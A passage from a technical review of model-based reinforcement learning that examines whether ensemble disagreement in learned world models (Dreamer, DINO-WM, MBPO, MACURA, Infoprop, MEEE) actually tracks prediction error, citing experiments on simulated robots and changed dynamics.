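where $\Phi$ is the cumulative distribution of a standard Gaussian. The last factor is the same for all states and actions. Every interval therefore stretches or shrinks in the same proportion, and the input with the smaller $\sigma$ still gets the narrower interval.

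In the earlier example of a reversed ranking, the members' predictions have a standard deviation of about 0.18 on one input, where the typical error of their mean is 2.0. On another input, the standard deviation is 0.32 and the typical error is 0.39. To match the error, the standard deviation must be multiplied by about 11 on the first input and about 1.2 on the second. Multiplying both standard deviations by the same factor still leaves the first input looking safer, although its error is five times as large. Malik and colleagues acknowledge that, conversely, a badly calibrated model can still work well if it ranks the agent's actions correctly.

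Recalibration also can't guarantee coverage on the inputs that a planner selects. Malik and colleagues define calibration as an average over inputs drawn independently from one distribution. Suppose a model's 68% intervals cover 69% of outcomes on 99% of inputs, and 5% on the rest. Overall coverage is still about 68%, so the calibration data shows no problem. If the model's errors on the other 1% make outcomes look better than they are, the planner may choose mostly from those inputs. The survey *Towards Safe World Models* likewise notes that good overall calibration does not ensure good calibration in rare, dangerous situations.

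Conformal prediction, a related family of methods, does guarantee coverage. With $n$ calibration recordings, the average coverage lies between the target and the target plus $1/(n+1)$, whatever the shape of the errors. This requires the new recording to be exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that their order carries no information. Data from a policy that has just changed to raise its predicted return breaks this condition. *Learning Barrier Certificates* (2021) lists as an open question how to obtain a dynamics model that is provably well calibrated when the data shifts.

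When the agent acts on a bad prediction in the online loop, it records the outcome, which can enter the next calibration set. But a few such transitions among thousands barely change a curve fitted to all of them.

Some newer methods vary the correction by input, so they can also correct the ranking. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (2026) uses camera images to determine which calibration data is relevant to the robot's current surroundings. In tests with a simulated robot moving in two dimensions, the method worked even when the calibration data came from other environments. A version without images could adjust for speed and action but could not distinguish familiar regions from unfamiliar ones.

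*HopCast* (Shahid and Fleming, 2025) replaces ensemble disagreement with a second network that looks up the errors a single deterministic model made in similar situations. Similarity depends on the starting state, the current state and the number of steps so far. Shahid and Fleming report better calibrated rollouts than ensembles gave on several simulated systems. They start from the premise that ensembles are well calibrated for one step and become miscalibrated as errors accumulate, whereas Singh found a large shortfall at the first step. Both of these newer approaches still depend on recorded outcomes from situations like the current one.

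### Disagreement as training proceeds

Zymla, Thiele and Pitz (2026), in *Adaptive Rollout Truncation Based on Epistemic Uncertainty*, rebuilt RWM-U and trained it on about 6 million transitions from a simulated ANYmal D. They had the model predict several steps ahead from its own predictions, and stopped each of these training rollouts once the heads' disagreement passed a threshold. Disagreement fell during training, so the rollouts grew longer. The final model had a smaller error over 32 steps than one always trained on 32-step rollouts (0.288 compared with 0.314), and it reached that model's accuracy with 72% fewer rollout steps.

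This shows that disagreement can be useful for scheduling training, but it is little evidence of whether disagreement tracks error. Zymla and colleagues do not report the correlation between the two. They also did not compare their method with a fixed schedule that gradually lengthens the rollouts, which might have worked just as well. Always using 8-step rollouts after the warm-up saved nearly as much computation and gave an even smaller error over 32 steps (0.274), though a larger one over 160 steps.

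Disagreement can fall because the members are learning the true dynamics or because they are settling on the same mistakes. On Acrobot, with very small networks, shared mistakes were part of the cause. Larger models may behave differently, and the study of ANYmal D can't settle this because its data was fixed in advance. Zymla and colleagues found that the released RWM-U model was less accurate on their data than their own version. This finding and the better results from the rebuilt ensembles suggest that the very low coverage Singh measured may be partly specific to that release.

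An online test would have to measure disagreement and true error on the states the planner proposes, before the agent visits them, and repeat the measurements after each round of retraining. In a simulator, this only requires applying the replay method that Lu and colleagues used to a model that is still learning.

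## Direct measurements in models with learned latent states

Many agents receive camera images rather than direct readings of positions and velocities. They learn a compact summary of the images, called a latent state, and make their predictions in that form. Disagreement is as easy to compute here as in a model of physical state, because it depends only on the predictions. Error is harder to measure, because the simulator contains no latent states. A prediction can be compared only with a latent state produced by the model's own encoder, the network that turns images into latent states.

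### Two kinds of latent model

Hafner, Lillicrap and colleagues (2018), in *Learning Latent Dynamics for Planning from Pixels*, introduced the recurrent state-space model (RSSM), which the Dreamer agents use up to DreamerV3. Its latent state has a deterministic part $h_t$ and a random part $z_t$. At each step the model computes

$$h_t = f(h_{t-1}, z_{t-1}, a_{t-1}), \qquad \hat z_t \sim p(\cdot \mid h_t), \qquad z_t \sim q(\cdot \mid h_t, o_t)$$

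Here $f$ is a recurrent network that updates the deterministic part from the previous latent state and action. The prior distribution $p$ predicts the random part before the new image $o_t$ arrives, and the posterior $q$ revises that prediction using the image. Training keeps enough information in the latent state to reconstruct the images and pulls the prior and posterior closer together. An imagined rollout has no images, so it uses the prior at every step.

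An RSSM is a single model, so measuring disagreement requires adding an ensemble. In *Uncertainty-aware Latent Safety Filters for Avoiding Out-of-Distribution Failures*, Seo, Nakamura and Bajcsy (2025) add five or ten small networks to a trained RSSM. Each network predicts the next latent state from the current latent state and action. Plan2Explore uses a similar ensemble to direct exploration. The RSSM still produces the rollout by itself, and the small networks' predictions serve only to measure disagreement at each step.

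*DINO-WM* (Zhou, Pan and colleagues, 2024) builds its world model on a pretrained image encoder, the general-purpose vision network DINOv2, and keeps the encoder's weights frozen. The encoder turns each frame into 256 patches of 384 numbers. A predictor learns to map the features of the last few frames and the actions to the features of the next frame. The agent searches for actions whose predicted features match those of a goal image. The predictor outputs a point prediction with no variance, so the natural way to estimate its uncertainty is to train several predictors and compare them. Because the predictors all share the encoder, their disagreement can't reflect uncertainty about anything the encoder leaves out.

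### Why latent error needs physical units

Distances between latent states have no physical units, and a small distance between a predicted state and the real one can hide a serious error. *The Intervention Gap in Latent World Models* (Vakalis, 2026) gives an example from LeWorldModel, which learns latent dynamics from video. The model had to predict how different motor commands would change the torso speed of Cheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, over five steps. The predicted and real changes in the latent state had a cosine similarity of 0.85 to 0.89, where 1 means identical directions. Yet the predicted effects on torso speed were less accurate than assuming the commands had no effect. The part of the predicted latent change that carried torso speed was nearly at right angles to the real effect and 1.7 to 2.6 times too large.

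The usual remedy is to use a probe, a small network that maps latent states to physical quantities such as positions and angles, and compare its outputs with the simulator's values. The probe makes its own errors, and it can fail if its input comes from the wrong part of the model. Vakalis tried to recover the current task quantities from six parts of a DreamerV3 model. Only the unnormalised scores that define the posterior distribution passed in all four versions of the model, while a sample from that distribution, which the rollout uses, passed in none.

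### Imagined rollouts in Dreamer

In *Biased Dreams*, Berger, Frauenknecht and colleagues trained Dreamer agents online for a million environment steps each on four control tasks (Cartpole Swingup, Cheetah Run, Hopper Hop and Walker Run), with five random seeds per task. They tried both a Gaussian RSSM and a categorical one, as in DreamerV3, with similar results. They added five one-step predictors to measure disagreement and a decoder to recover the robot's physical state. The decoder barely affected the agents' performance.

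After training, they ranked latent states by disagreement and took the ten lowest from each run as familiar starting points and the ten highest as unfamiliar ones. From each, they ran ten imagined rollouts of 50 steps under the trained policy. They then applied the same actions in the simulator and measured how far the predicted body positions were from the simulator's.

The physical error grew whether predictions started from familiar or unfamiliar states. Disagreement stayed low and steady when they started from familiar states. When they started from unfamiliar states, it was high at first but soon fell to the same level. Predictions from familiar states stayed accurate when the model received a new image at every step and so predicted only one step ahead. The same decoder produced both sets of measurements, so a poor decoder is unlikely to explain the growing error.

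The way they chose the unfamiliar states probably explains part of the fall in disagreement. A state with one of the highest values among tens of thousands will usually lead to a less extreme one, whatever the model does. But this doesn't explain why error grew in predictions that started from familiar states while disagreement stayed flat.

In imagined rollouts from 1,000 random starting states per run, the model also predicted more reward than the same actions earned in the simulator. Its one-step reward predictions from real images were accurate. The overestimation in rollouts differs from MBPO on physical states, where imagined returns tended to be lower than real ones.

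#### The attractor mechanism

Berger and colleagues propose that RSSM rollouts have an attractor: each predicted step tends to lead back towards latent states that were common in the training data. The five predictors agree in those states, so disagreement falls. If a trained agent's data mostly shows successful behaviour, the familiar states also have high rewards, which would explain the inflated predictions.

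An example shows how disagreement can track one-step error but fail to track rollout error. Let one number describe a robot's posture, with 0 for running and 10 for lying on its back. The real robot stays at 10, but at each step the model moves the posture 20% of the way back to 0. Suppose disagreement is a tenth of the posture's distance from 0. At the start, disagreement is 1.0 and the rollout error is zero. After ten steps, the model predicts a posture of 1.07, so disagreement is 0.11 and the rollout error is 8.9. Disagreement at every imagined state is exactly half the error that the next step will add, so it ranks one-step errors perfectly. A running total of disagreement would grow with the rollout error here, but disagreement at the current step falls as the rollout error grows.

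Berger and colleagues looked for the attractor by projecting latent states onto two dimensions and drawing arrows to show the typical direction of each step. On Cheetah Run, a rollout from an unfamiliar state moved into the main flow of arrows and followed it. They made a similar plot for an ensemble that predicts physical states on HalfCheetah. There, the rollout from an unfamiliar state became unstable, with large errors and high disagreement, so the failure was visible.

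Berger and colleagues present this visual evidence as qualitative observations, not definitive findings. A two-dimensional projection can make separate paths appear to meet. Each picture shows individual rollouts from the best training run, selected because their average disagreement was the lowest or highest. The comparison on HalfCheetah also changed the benchmark environment, the learning algorithm and the type of input, so it can't show that the RSSM caused the difference. The policy had trained in the same model and may have learned to exploit its errors, which could also explain the inflated rewards.

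A simpler reason the predictors might miss these errors is that they are trained to imitate the model's own update. Their target is $h_{t+1}$, the deterministic part of the next latent state, which the RSSM computes from the current latent state and action without using the next image. If the predictors agree, the update is probably similar to ones they were trained on, but it may still be physically wrong.

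### Ranking errors with frozen image features

Vakalis tested PreJEPA, a family of models in which five predictors share a frozen DINOv2 encoder and differ in their random initialisation. An RSSM, by contrast, learns its encoder and dynamics together. On Cheetah, the rank correlation between the predictors' disagreement and the error in the predicted features was 0.678 on data from a policy trained for the task, but 0.027 (95% interval −0.029 to 0.080) on data from random actions. Disagreement on the random-action data therefore carried little or no information about which errors were larger.

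A further experiment separately varied how familiar the starting situation and the planned actions were. The ranking got worse as either became less familiar. This is a problem for a planner because it will often consider action sequences that the agent has never tried, even when it starts from a familiar situation.

One might expect to improve the signal by adding the distance from the training data. Vakalis gave disagreement and distance equal weight in a combined score, which ranked errors slightly better than disagreement alone in the PreJEPA family, by 0.024. With the weights fixed, the score then went to two other kinds of model:

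| Model | Disagreement alone | Distance alone | Combined score | Change from adding distance (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2 | 0.776 | 0.521 | 0.756 | −0.020 (−0.028 to −0.010) |
| LeWorldModel | 0.417 | 0.140 | 0.388 | −0.028 (−0.050 to −0.007) |

The values are rank correlations with the error at the end of a short rollout. Adding distance made the ranking slightly but reliably worse in both models. Distance alone was much weaker than disagreement, which fits what Lu and colleagues found, that ensemble uncertainty followed dynamics error more closely than distribution shift. The result rules out only one fixed formula on one task, and a weight fitted to each model might still help. Disagreement alone remained informative in both models, so the 0.027 isn't typical of all latent models.

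In *Nothing to Disagree About*, Khan and Šiljak (2026) measured physical error instead of feature error. They used DINO-WM on Push-T, where a round pusher moves a T-shaped block across a surface. Their ensemble had three predictors, each trained on a random sample of 4,000 episodes. A probe recovered the position of the block, which is 120 pixels across, from real held-out frames with a typical error of 2.7 pixels.

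Khan and Šiljak found a rank correlation of 0.56 between disagreement and physical error for one-step predictions under familiar conditions. Both disagreement and error tend to be larger when the block moves more, but a correlation of 0.41 remained after they held the block's displacement fixed. In imagined rollouts, the correlation fell from 0.56 at the first step to 0.22 by step 15. These figures compare rollouts at the same step. Pooling all the steps gives a higher correlation, but the step number alone then ranks errors as well as disagreement does. In Singh's state-based robot model, disagreement ranked errors better than the step number did, even though it was far smaller than the actual error.

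Disagreement on Push-T also ranked predictions by latent error much better than by physical error. A test that measured only latent error would therefore have overstated how useful disagreement is to a planner.

Hansen and Wang (2026), in *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable*, report a stronger relation in a much larger latent model with 350 million parameters, trained on 200 simulated tasks. The model generates predictions from random noise, and they measured how much those predictions varied between noise samples. This is the spread within one model, not disagreement between several. When divided by the usual amount of motion in the scene, the spread had a rank correlation of about 0.80 with rollout error on 9,000 held-out sequences.

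The correlation of 0.80 isn't directly comparable with the figures from Push-T. Hansen and Wang measured error by image quality, relative to repeating the last frame. Repeating a frame works badly in a fast scene, so motion affects both variables and may account for some of the correlation. However, their signals detected failures better than motion alone did. The sequences also came from all 200 tasks, so part of the correlation may reflect which tasks are hard rather than which predictions within a task are wrong.

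#### Does the attractor appear in these models?

Khan and Šiljak did not reproduce the attractor. Over 50 imagined steps from familiar starting points, disagreement rose roughly linearly, and only its ability to rank errors declined. Vakalis found some of the effects an attractor would produce. The PreJEPA rollouts moved towards the training data and away from the real trajectories, and different actions led to outcomes that were too similar. But the rollouts did not pass the combined test for an attractor that Vakalis had specified in advance.

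The experiments produced rollouts differently, which could matter. On Push-T, the ensemble took its own predictions as input for the next step, so differences between members could build up. In the Dreamer experiments, a separate model produced the rollout, and the predictors' disagreement was measured afresh at each state. The attractor may also depend on how an RSSM learns its latent states, as Berger and colleagues suspect. The evidence doesn't settle which explanation is right, but a rollout can clearly become unreliable without a fall in disagreement.

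### When the dynamics change

The results so far concern inputs that were more or less familiar, in environments that still worked as they had during training. Khan and Šiljak also changed the environment. They used one-step predictions from the last three real frames, because those frames can show the effects of the change. An imagined rollout has the same starting image and planned actions as before, so the change can't affect its disagreement.

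They compared 200 pairs of rollouts. Both rollouts in a pair had the same starting state and actions, but they changed the environment partway through one of them. The table shows the factor by which this change multiplied each quantity.

| Change | Physical error | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|
| Slippery floor, on which the block keeps sliding | 2.79 | 0.77 |
| More friction between pusher and block | 1.45 | 1.07 |
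| Block shoved by 80 pixels, at the moment of the shove | 11.2 | 1.00 |
| Different lighting | No physical effect | 1.13 |

The slippery floor almost tripled the error but reduced disagreement by about a quarter. A disagreement threshold that gave a false alarm in 5% of unchanged rollouts gave an alarm in only 2% of rollouts on the slippery floor. The block moved almost twice as far per step there, and disagreement rises with movement under normal conditions, so reduced movement does not explain the drop. The shove is a weaker test because no input contains any sign of it when it happens. But two steps later, with the displaced block in view, disagreement was still below normal, at 0.74.

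The change in lighting raised disagreement the most, although the simulated physics stayed the same. It gave the predictors unfamiliar images, whereas the slippery floor changed the outcome of a given situation and action. An ensemble can respond to unfamiliar images without any information about whether outcomes have changed.

In *When World Models Lie*, Cao and Bansal (2026) report a similar failure in DreamerV3. They trained the model on images of a simulated car, then added a slippery zone in which the car moved 1.5 times as fast. Disagreement was no higher inside the zone than outside it and stayed below its alarm threshold until the car hit an obstacle.

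#### The motion-removal test

Khan and Šiljak tested whether disagreement missed the slippery floor because the frozen features carry no sign of it. They trained a classifier on the features of the same three frames that the predictors receive. It distinguished a slippery floor from a normal one with a score of 0.77, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. The features therefore contained some of the necessary information, although the classifier may have relied on where the block ended up instead of how it moved.

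They then removed the motion from the predictors' input by replacing the two earlier frames with copies of the current one, while keeping the real actions. On the slippery floor, the block travels a median of 46 pixels across three frames, so a predictor needs its motion to tell where it will slide next. Yet the latent error of the publicly released DINO-WM predictor fell by 2.5%, and that of the three new members rose by only 2% to 3%. Disagreement rose by 5%.

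As a control, replacing the earlier frames with frames from a different rollout raised latent error by 6% to 65% and disagreement by 24% to 28%. The predictors use the earlier frames but make almost no use of how the block moved between them.

The training data explains why, since a predictor could fit it well without learning to infer friction from motion. On the normal floor, the block moves only while the pusher touches it, so the current frame and the action nearly determine the next frame. The data also contains only one level of friction. Khan and Šiljak found that the original software applied its friction setting to the wrong kind of object, so contact between pusher and block was always frictionless.

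#### Would more varied members help?

Khan and Šiljak don't expect a more diverse ensemble to help. Different initial weights or data samples can make members extrapolate differently from the information they use. But if no member uses the block's motion, a change that appears only in that motion can't make their predictions differ. Khan and Šiljak suggest changing the predictor instead, so that it receives the object's motion directly or estimates the current dynamics from recent history.

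This argument is convincing for members that differ only in initial weights and data samples, but less so for members with randomised priors. The fixed random network in each of these members responds to motion whether or not motion was useful in training. A block that slides without being pushed is an unusual input, so the random networks might produce different outputs that the members were never trained to cancel. Khan and Šiljak list randomised priors and different encoders as controls still to run. Even if either increased disagreement on the slippery floor, it wouldn't make the predictions more accurate.

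The experiment covered one task and used only three ensemble members, each trained for about 5% of the released predictor's training steps. Longer training could change the level of disagreement and therefore the alarm rates. The motion-removal result is more secure because the released predictor behaved the same way. Probe error was also considerable in the tests with changed physics, at 4.8 pixels compared with a median prediction error of 7.9. But correcting for the probe's bias increased the effect of the slippery floor on error from 2.79 to 3.04.

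### Error observed after acting

An agent can also measure its error directly by predicting the next latent state, acting, and comparing the prediction with the latent state it infers from the new image. In the Push-T tests, this error rose by a factor of 2.08 on the slippery floor, 1.30 with more friction and 5.08 after the shove. An alarm based on this error, with its threshold again set to give 5% false alarms, detected 85% of the shoves as they happened.

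Cao and Bansal use observed error in a safety filter, which replaces an agent's chosen action with a safer one when a learned value function predicts danger. At each step:

1. The filter computes the distance $e_t = \|z_t - \hat z_t\|$ between the inferred and predicted latent states.
2. It sets a radius $q_{t+1}$ so that a fraction $1-\alpha_{t+1}$ of recent errors would fall inside it.
3. It predicts the next latent state, searches within that radius for the most dangerous state, and uses the value of that state to judge the proposed action.

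If the latest error was larger than its radius, the filter becomes more cautious. The rule, known as adaptive conformal inference, is

$$\alpha_{t+1} = \alpha_t + \lambda(\alpha - \mathrm{err}_t)$$

where $\mathrm{err}_t$ is 1 if the error exceeded the radius and 0 otherwise. With their settings of $\alpha = 0.2$ and $\lambda = 0.05$, a miss lowers $\alpha_t$ by 0.04, for example moving the radius from the 80th to the 84th percentile of past errors. A step without a miss raises $\alpha_t$ by 0.01. Over $T$ steps, the fraction of misses is then within $17/T$ of 20%, so after 1,000 steps it lies between 18.3% and 21.7%. Unlike ordinary conformal prediction, this doesn't require new data to resemble old data. In practice, though, Cao and Bansal cap the radius to exclude meaningless latent states, and the guarantee for the capped version again requires new trajectories to resemble the calibration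 data.

Observed error rose as soon as the car entered the slippery zone, and the filter steered the car away from the obstacle. The method also did well on a real robot arm that had to tip a tomato from a dustpan into a bin. When the model received images that were ten steps old, the method rescued twice as many failing attempts as the best of the other methods. Disagreement again stayed below its threshold in the example that Cao and Bansal examined.

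Disagreement did rise in some of the robot-arm tests. The filter from Seo and colleagues treats high disagreement as unsafe. It flagged the action as unfamiliar when the arm suddenly jerked the tomato out of the dustpan, and it prevented many failures. In a simulated task of placing a globe beside a vase, the filter flagged so many states that the arm often stalled, but it also had the fewest failures when Cao and Bansal disturbed the model.

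Observed error can be measured only after the agent acts. It can show that the model has been wrong recently, but the agent can't use it to compare plans it hasn't tried, and a first mistake may already do damage. It can also understate the model's true error, because an RSSM's inferred state depends partly on its own prediction. And because the error is measured in latent space, a change of lighting may raise both observed error and disagreement.

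### Agents that keep retraining

Vakalis and Khan and Šiljak tested predictors that had finished training. An online agent can learn from its failed predictions, so their results describe the period before it has trained on data from the new situation. For example, if the agent keeps trying random actions in a familiar environment, those actions should soon become familiar too.

The Dreamer results are more worrying for online learning because those agents had collected their own data and retrained on it throughout a million steps. Their final models still overestimated rewards while disagreement stayed low. Only the final models were measured, so it is unclear whether retraining had made the problem smaller.

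Hansen and Wang show that new data can correct large errors quickly. On ten tasks their model had never encountered, its predicted images were initially much worse than a repeated last frame. After retraining on 50 trajectories per task, they were better than a repeated frame. It mattered which parts of the model were retrained. With data from random actions, the following results are relative to repeating the last frame, in decibels of image quality:

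| Training on the new tasks | Image quality of rollouts |
|---|---|
| None | −12.4 |
| Dynamics model only | −11.3 |
| Encoder, decoder and dynamics model | +2.7 |

An agent with a frozen encoder can't make the last kind of correction. A general-purpose encoder such as DINOv2 may need it less often, since it was trained on far more varied images. Retraining an encoder also changes the latent space. The same physical error can correspond to a different latent distance afterward, so a disagreement threshold chosen early in training may need resetting later.

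Data from changed dynamics is harder to learn from if the inputs don't show which dynamics apply. Suppose an agent has recorded equal amounts of data on normal and slippery floors, and its predictors make no use of motion. If the block stops on one floor and slides 20 pixels on the other, predictors trained on squared error will all predict a slide of about 10 pixels. They will agree with each other and be wrong on both floors. Using motion would reduce their error on the mixed data, and Khan and Šiljak think that training with varied friction would very likely solve this problem. They add that the next change may involve something else that was constant throughout training.

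## Experiments that use disagreement to limit trust in the model

Unlike PETS, ME-TRPO and MBPO, several later algorithms give the agent a disagreement score. They compute it at every imagined step and use it to end a rollout, give a sample less weight or rule out an action. Experiments with these algorithms come closer to testing disagreement as an estimate of model error than ablations that only add or remove ensemble members, although most still measure success by return.

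### MACURA: ending rollouts where the members disagree

MBPO sets its rollout lengths by a fixed schedule. MACURA, the 2024 algorithm that Frauenknecht and colleagues built on MBPO, lets each rollout run until the ensemble disagrees too much. Its measure is the geometric Jensen-Shannon divergence, averaged over all pairs of the seven members. Each round of rollouts has five steps:

1. The algorithm picks 200 or 400 recorded states and predicts one step from each, using the current policy and a random ensemble member.
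2. It takes the 95th percentile of the disagreement on these first steps as a base level. The agent has really visited the starting states, so this is a high value for a familiar state.
3. It averages the base levels $u_1, \dots, u_N$ from all rounds so far and multiplies by a scaling factor $\xi$ to get a threshold:

$$\kappa = \frac{\xi}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} u_n$$

4. If the disagreement at a step is below $\kappa$, the algorithm keeps the transition and continues the rollout. Otherwise it discards the transition and stops, which can happen at the first step. No rollout runs for more than ten steps.
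5. SAC trains on the resulting data, with fewer updates when the rollouts have produced less of it.

The theoretical case for this rule is a bound on the return. Let $\mathcal{E}$ be a set of states, and let $\delta_{\mathcal{E}}$ be the model's largest one-step error in that set, as a difference in probability. Start a real rollout and an imagined one from the same state in $\mathcal{E}$, and stop both just before either of them leaves it, at step $T$. Then

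$$\eta(\pi) \ge \hat\eta(\pi) - 2r_{\max}\,\delta_{\mathcal{E}}\sum_{t=0}^{T}\gamma^t\,(t+1)$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, rewards between 0 and 1, a ten-step rollout and a maximum error of 0.01, the real return is at most 1.04 below the imagined return, out of a possible 9.56. This bound is much tighter than MBPO's first one, mainly because it leaves out any return after the rollout ends.

The algorithm can't apply the bound directly, because it never runs the real rollout and doesn't know $\delta_{\mathcal{E}}$. It checks only whether the imagined rollout leaves $\mathcal{E}$, which it defines as the set of states where disagreement is below $\kappa$. To justify this definition, Frauenknecht and colleagues assume that each network has enough capacity to represent the dynamics, and that the ensemble is accurate enough wherever its members agree. The bound therefore shows why an agent would benefit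 from avoiding model error, but not that disagreement identifies where the error is.

Frauenknecht and colleagues checked this assumption on a simulated pendulum. They trained an ensemble on ten trajectories and mapped disagreement and true error over the whole two-dimensional state space. Both were low near the data and rose farther from it. They also mapped the measure used by M2AC, a 2020 algorithm that adapts rollout lengths too. This measure compares one random ensemble member with the rest, and it was low around the upright position, where the error was high. These comparisons are visual, and a pendulum is much easier to model than a walking robot.

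On five simulated robots, MACURA generally learned faster than MBPO and reached higher final returns, with the clearest gains in speed on Humanoid and Ant. It also did better on HalfCheetah when Frauenknecht and colleagues added hidden noise to the actions. However, the two algorithms also explored differently in the main comparison. MACURA explored with pink noise, which is random but correlated over time, while MBPO added no noise to its actions. MBPO matched MACURA in some environments when it also used pink noise, but MACURA was still the best in most environments when neither algorithm used noise.

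The scaling factor $\xi$ had to be tuned for each task, and the chosen values ranged from 0.3 on Walker to 30 on Hopper, so no single multiple of the base level marks where a model stops being useful. On Humanoid, learning became unstable when $\xi$ was either too high or too low. Frauenknecht and colleagues attribute the instability at high values to model exploitation. At low values, they suspect that strict filtering left such a narrow range of data that the value networks overfitted. If so, the best threshold for learning is not the one that gives the most accurate data, and we can infer little about the size of the model's error from a tuned threshold.

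### Infoprop: separating the two kinds of uncertainty

MACURA checks each step separately, so small errors can add up without any single step exceeding the threshold. It also continues each rollout from a random member's prediction, which adds the differences between members to the rollout as if they were noise in the environment. *On Rollouts in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Frauenknecht, Subhasish and colleagues, 2025) addresses both problems with a method called Infoprop.

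For a state with one component, let member $i$ predict a mean $\mu_i$ and a variance $\sigma_i^2$. Infoprop produces the next state as follows:

1. It combines the $K$ members into one estimate of the real outcome, with more weight on members that predict less noise:

$$S = \left(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{1}{\sigma_i^2}\right)^{-1}, \qquad m = \frac{S}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\frac{\mu_i}{\sigma_i^2}$$

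Here $m$ is the estimated mean and $S$ the estimated aleatoric variance.

2. It estimates the epistemic variance from the distances between the members and $m$:

$$D = \frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}(\mu_i-m)^2$$

If all members predict the same amount of noise, $D$ equals $V$.

3. It draws a sample $x$ from a random member, as MBPO does. This sample contains both kinds of uncertainty.
4. It works out which real outcomes could lie behind the sample. With $k = S/(S+D)$, these have mean $m + k(x-m)$ and variance $(1-k)S$. The next state is a random draw from this Gaussian.

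The last step is a Kalman update, the standard way to combine a prediction with a noisy measurement. In the earlier example, the five members predict speeds of 0.8, 1.0, 1.0, 1.2 and 2.0, each with a variance of 0.25, so $m = 1.2$, $S = 0.25$, $D = 0.176$ and $k = 0.59$. If the sample is 2.0, Infoprop moves it back to about 1.67 and adds noise with a variance of 0.10. Over many samples, its next states have a variance of 0.25, which is the aleatoric part alone. Sampling from random members gives a variance of 0.426.

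#### Tracking corruption along a rollout

The variance $(1-k)S$, which equals $SD/(S+D)$, shows how unclear the real outcome remains once the sample is known. Infoprop converts it into an entropy, a measure of lost information in bits:

$$H = \frac{1}{2}\log_2\left(2\pi e\,\frac{SD}{S+D}\right) - \log_2 \Delta$$

where $\Delta$ is the resolution at which the state matters. A rollout stops when $H$ for a single step exceeds the 99th percentile of its values on the recorded data. It also stops when the sum of $H$ over all steps so far exceeds 100 times the 1st percentile. A rollout can therefore run for about 100 steps if every prediction is as precise as the best ones on the data. Infoprop applies these limits to each component of the state separately and recomputes them after every retraining. Frauenknecht and colleagues used the same percentiles and the same factor of 100 on all four of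 their main tasks.

A running total keeps earlier losses, whereas step-by-step disagreement can fall, as it did during the Dreamer agents' imagined rollouts. The Infoprop experiments use physical states, so they don't show whether a running total would have detected those failures in latent space.

Infoprop relies on two assumptions about the region where it accepts predictions: the members' predictions are right on average, and they don't underestimate the noise in the environment. The first assumption rules out shared error, which $D$ can't detect. As evidence for the assumptions, Frauenknecht and colleagues report that Infoprop's rollouts of a one-dimensional random walk had no substantial bias and slightly more spread than the real ones, and that its rollouts on the simulated robots behaved similarly.

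Increasing disagreement can also raise the entropy only so far, because $SD/(S+D)$ can never exceed $S$. In the example, raising $D$ from 0.176 to 10 raises this quantity only from 0.103 to 0.244. When the members are far apart, the score depends mostly on how much noise they predict, so Infoprop's stopping rule is not a test of disagreement alone. Lower predicted noise reduces Infoprop's score but raises MACURA's.

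#### Results

After 120,000 steps of training on Hopper, Frauenknecht and colleagues ran 20-step rollouts with Infoprop and with random-member sampling, without any stopping rule. For the one state component they plotted, Infoprop's rollouts came much closer to the real distribution. The improvement came from combining the members instead of choosing one at random. Truncation can't explain it, because the rollouts had equal lengths. The use of disagreement as a warning can't explain it either, because they prove that Infoprop's next states have the same distribution as direct draws from the combined estimate, whose mean $m$ and variance $S$ one can compute without $D$.

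When these rollouts and the stopping rules replaced MBPO's, the agent did at least as well as MACURA and much better than MBPO. Its rollouts were substantially longer on every task except Ant. On Humanoid, its returns became unstable late in training, even though the imagined data still matched the real distribution.

Another test on Hopper showed that cleaner data can make learning worse. Lowering the single-step limit from the 99th to the 97th percentile gave the best data but unstable returns, while raising it to the 99.99th made learning steadier. When Frauenknecht and colleagues added layer normalisation, which keeps a network's internal signals in a stable range, learning was stable even at the 97th percentile. They think the policy and value networks overfitted to the cleaner data. This fits the hypothesis in *Is Model Ensemble Necessary?* that the noise from an ensemble helps by smoothing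 the value function. It may also help explain why ME-TRPO did best with a randomly chosen ensemble member at every step, although Infoprop's rollouts are more accurate.

### Weighting imagined samples

An agent can also keep every imagined transition and learn less from the doubtful ones. Yao, Xiao and colleagues (2021), in *Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning via Model-Ensemble Exploration and Exploitation*, or MEEE, multiply SAC's training loss for each transition by

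$$w = \frac{1}{1+e^{20V}} + \frac{1}{2}$$

where $V$ is the variance of the means, as before, except that they divide by $K-1$ instead of $K$. A transition with no disagreement has a weight of 1, and one with $V = 0.1$ has a weight of 0.62. The weight never falls below 0.5, so even the most doubtful transition has half the influence of a certain one.

MEEE also uses disagreement to guide exploration, so its overall lead over MBPO doesn't isolate the effect of the weights. Yao and colleagues therefore tested the weights alone, with four runs per task. The weights worked well on Ant and Walker but poorly on Humanoid. They suggest the weights help most where the ensemble's bias is severe. That would be surprising if the ensemble members shared the bias, because shared error doesn't raise $V$. The weights also make the average loss smaller, which could affect training by itself.

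### Could shorter rollouts explain the gains?

Stopping rollouts when ensemble members disagree also changes their length, and the MBPO experiments showed that length affects performance by itself. One way to separate the effect of length from that of disagreement is to compare the algorithm with a fixed schedule that has the same average rollout length at each stage of training. Another is to shuffle the disagreement scores between rollouts, so that the same number stop at each step but which ones stop is random. For MEEE, the equivalent is to shuffle the weights between samples. The papers on MACURA, Infoprop and MEEE report none of these controls.

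Shorter rollouts could account for much of the gap between MBPO and MACURA on Humanoid, where MBPO's schedule rises to 25 steps and MACURA stops at ten. They cannot explain the gains on Walker, where MBPO uses one-step rollouts throughout. MACURA's rollouts on that task start short and grow beyond one step as the model improves, and Infoprop's are longer still. The gains on Walker could still have come from a well-timed increase in length that a fixed schedule could copy.

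Frauenknecht and colleagues also changed the uncertainty measure and kept the rest of MACURA the same. On Humanoid, the variance of the members' means and the variance of the whole mixture both worked, but not as well as the original measure. With M2AC's measure, the agent reached a return of about 7,000 and then its performance collapsed. The choice of measure matters, but the measures may also have produced different rollout lengths.

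The same experiment contains a better-controlled comparison, though Frauenknecht and colleagues don't present it as one. M2AC ranks its rollouts by uncertainty and stops a fixed share of them after each step, so the distribution of rollout lengths is the same whichever measure it uses. With MACURA's measure instead of its own, M2AC learned slightly faster and reached slightly higher returns, with less variation between runs. This suggests that it matters which rollouts stop, not only how many. The evidence is limited because M2AC also subtracts an uncertainty penalty from the reward, and changing the measure may have changed that penalty too. Both measures are forms of disagreement, so the comparison doesn't show how M2AC would do with a random ranking.

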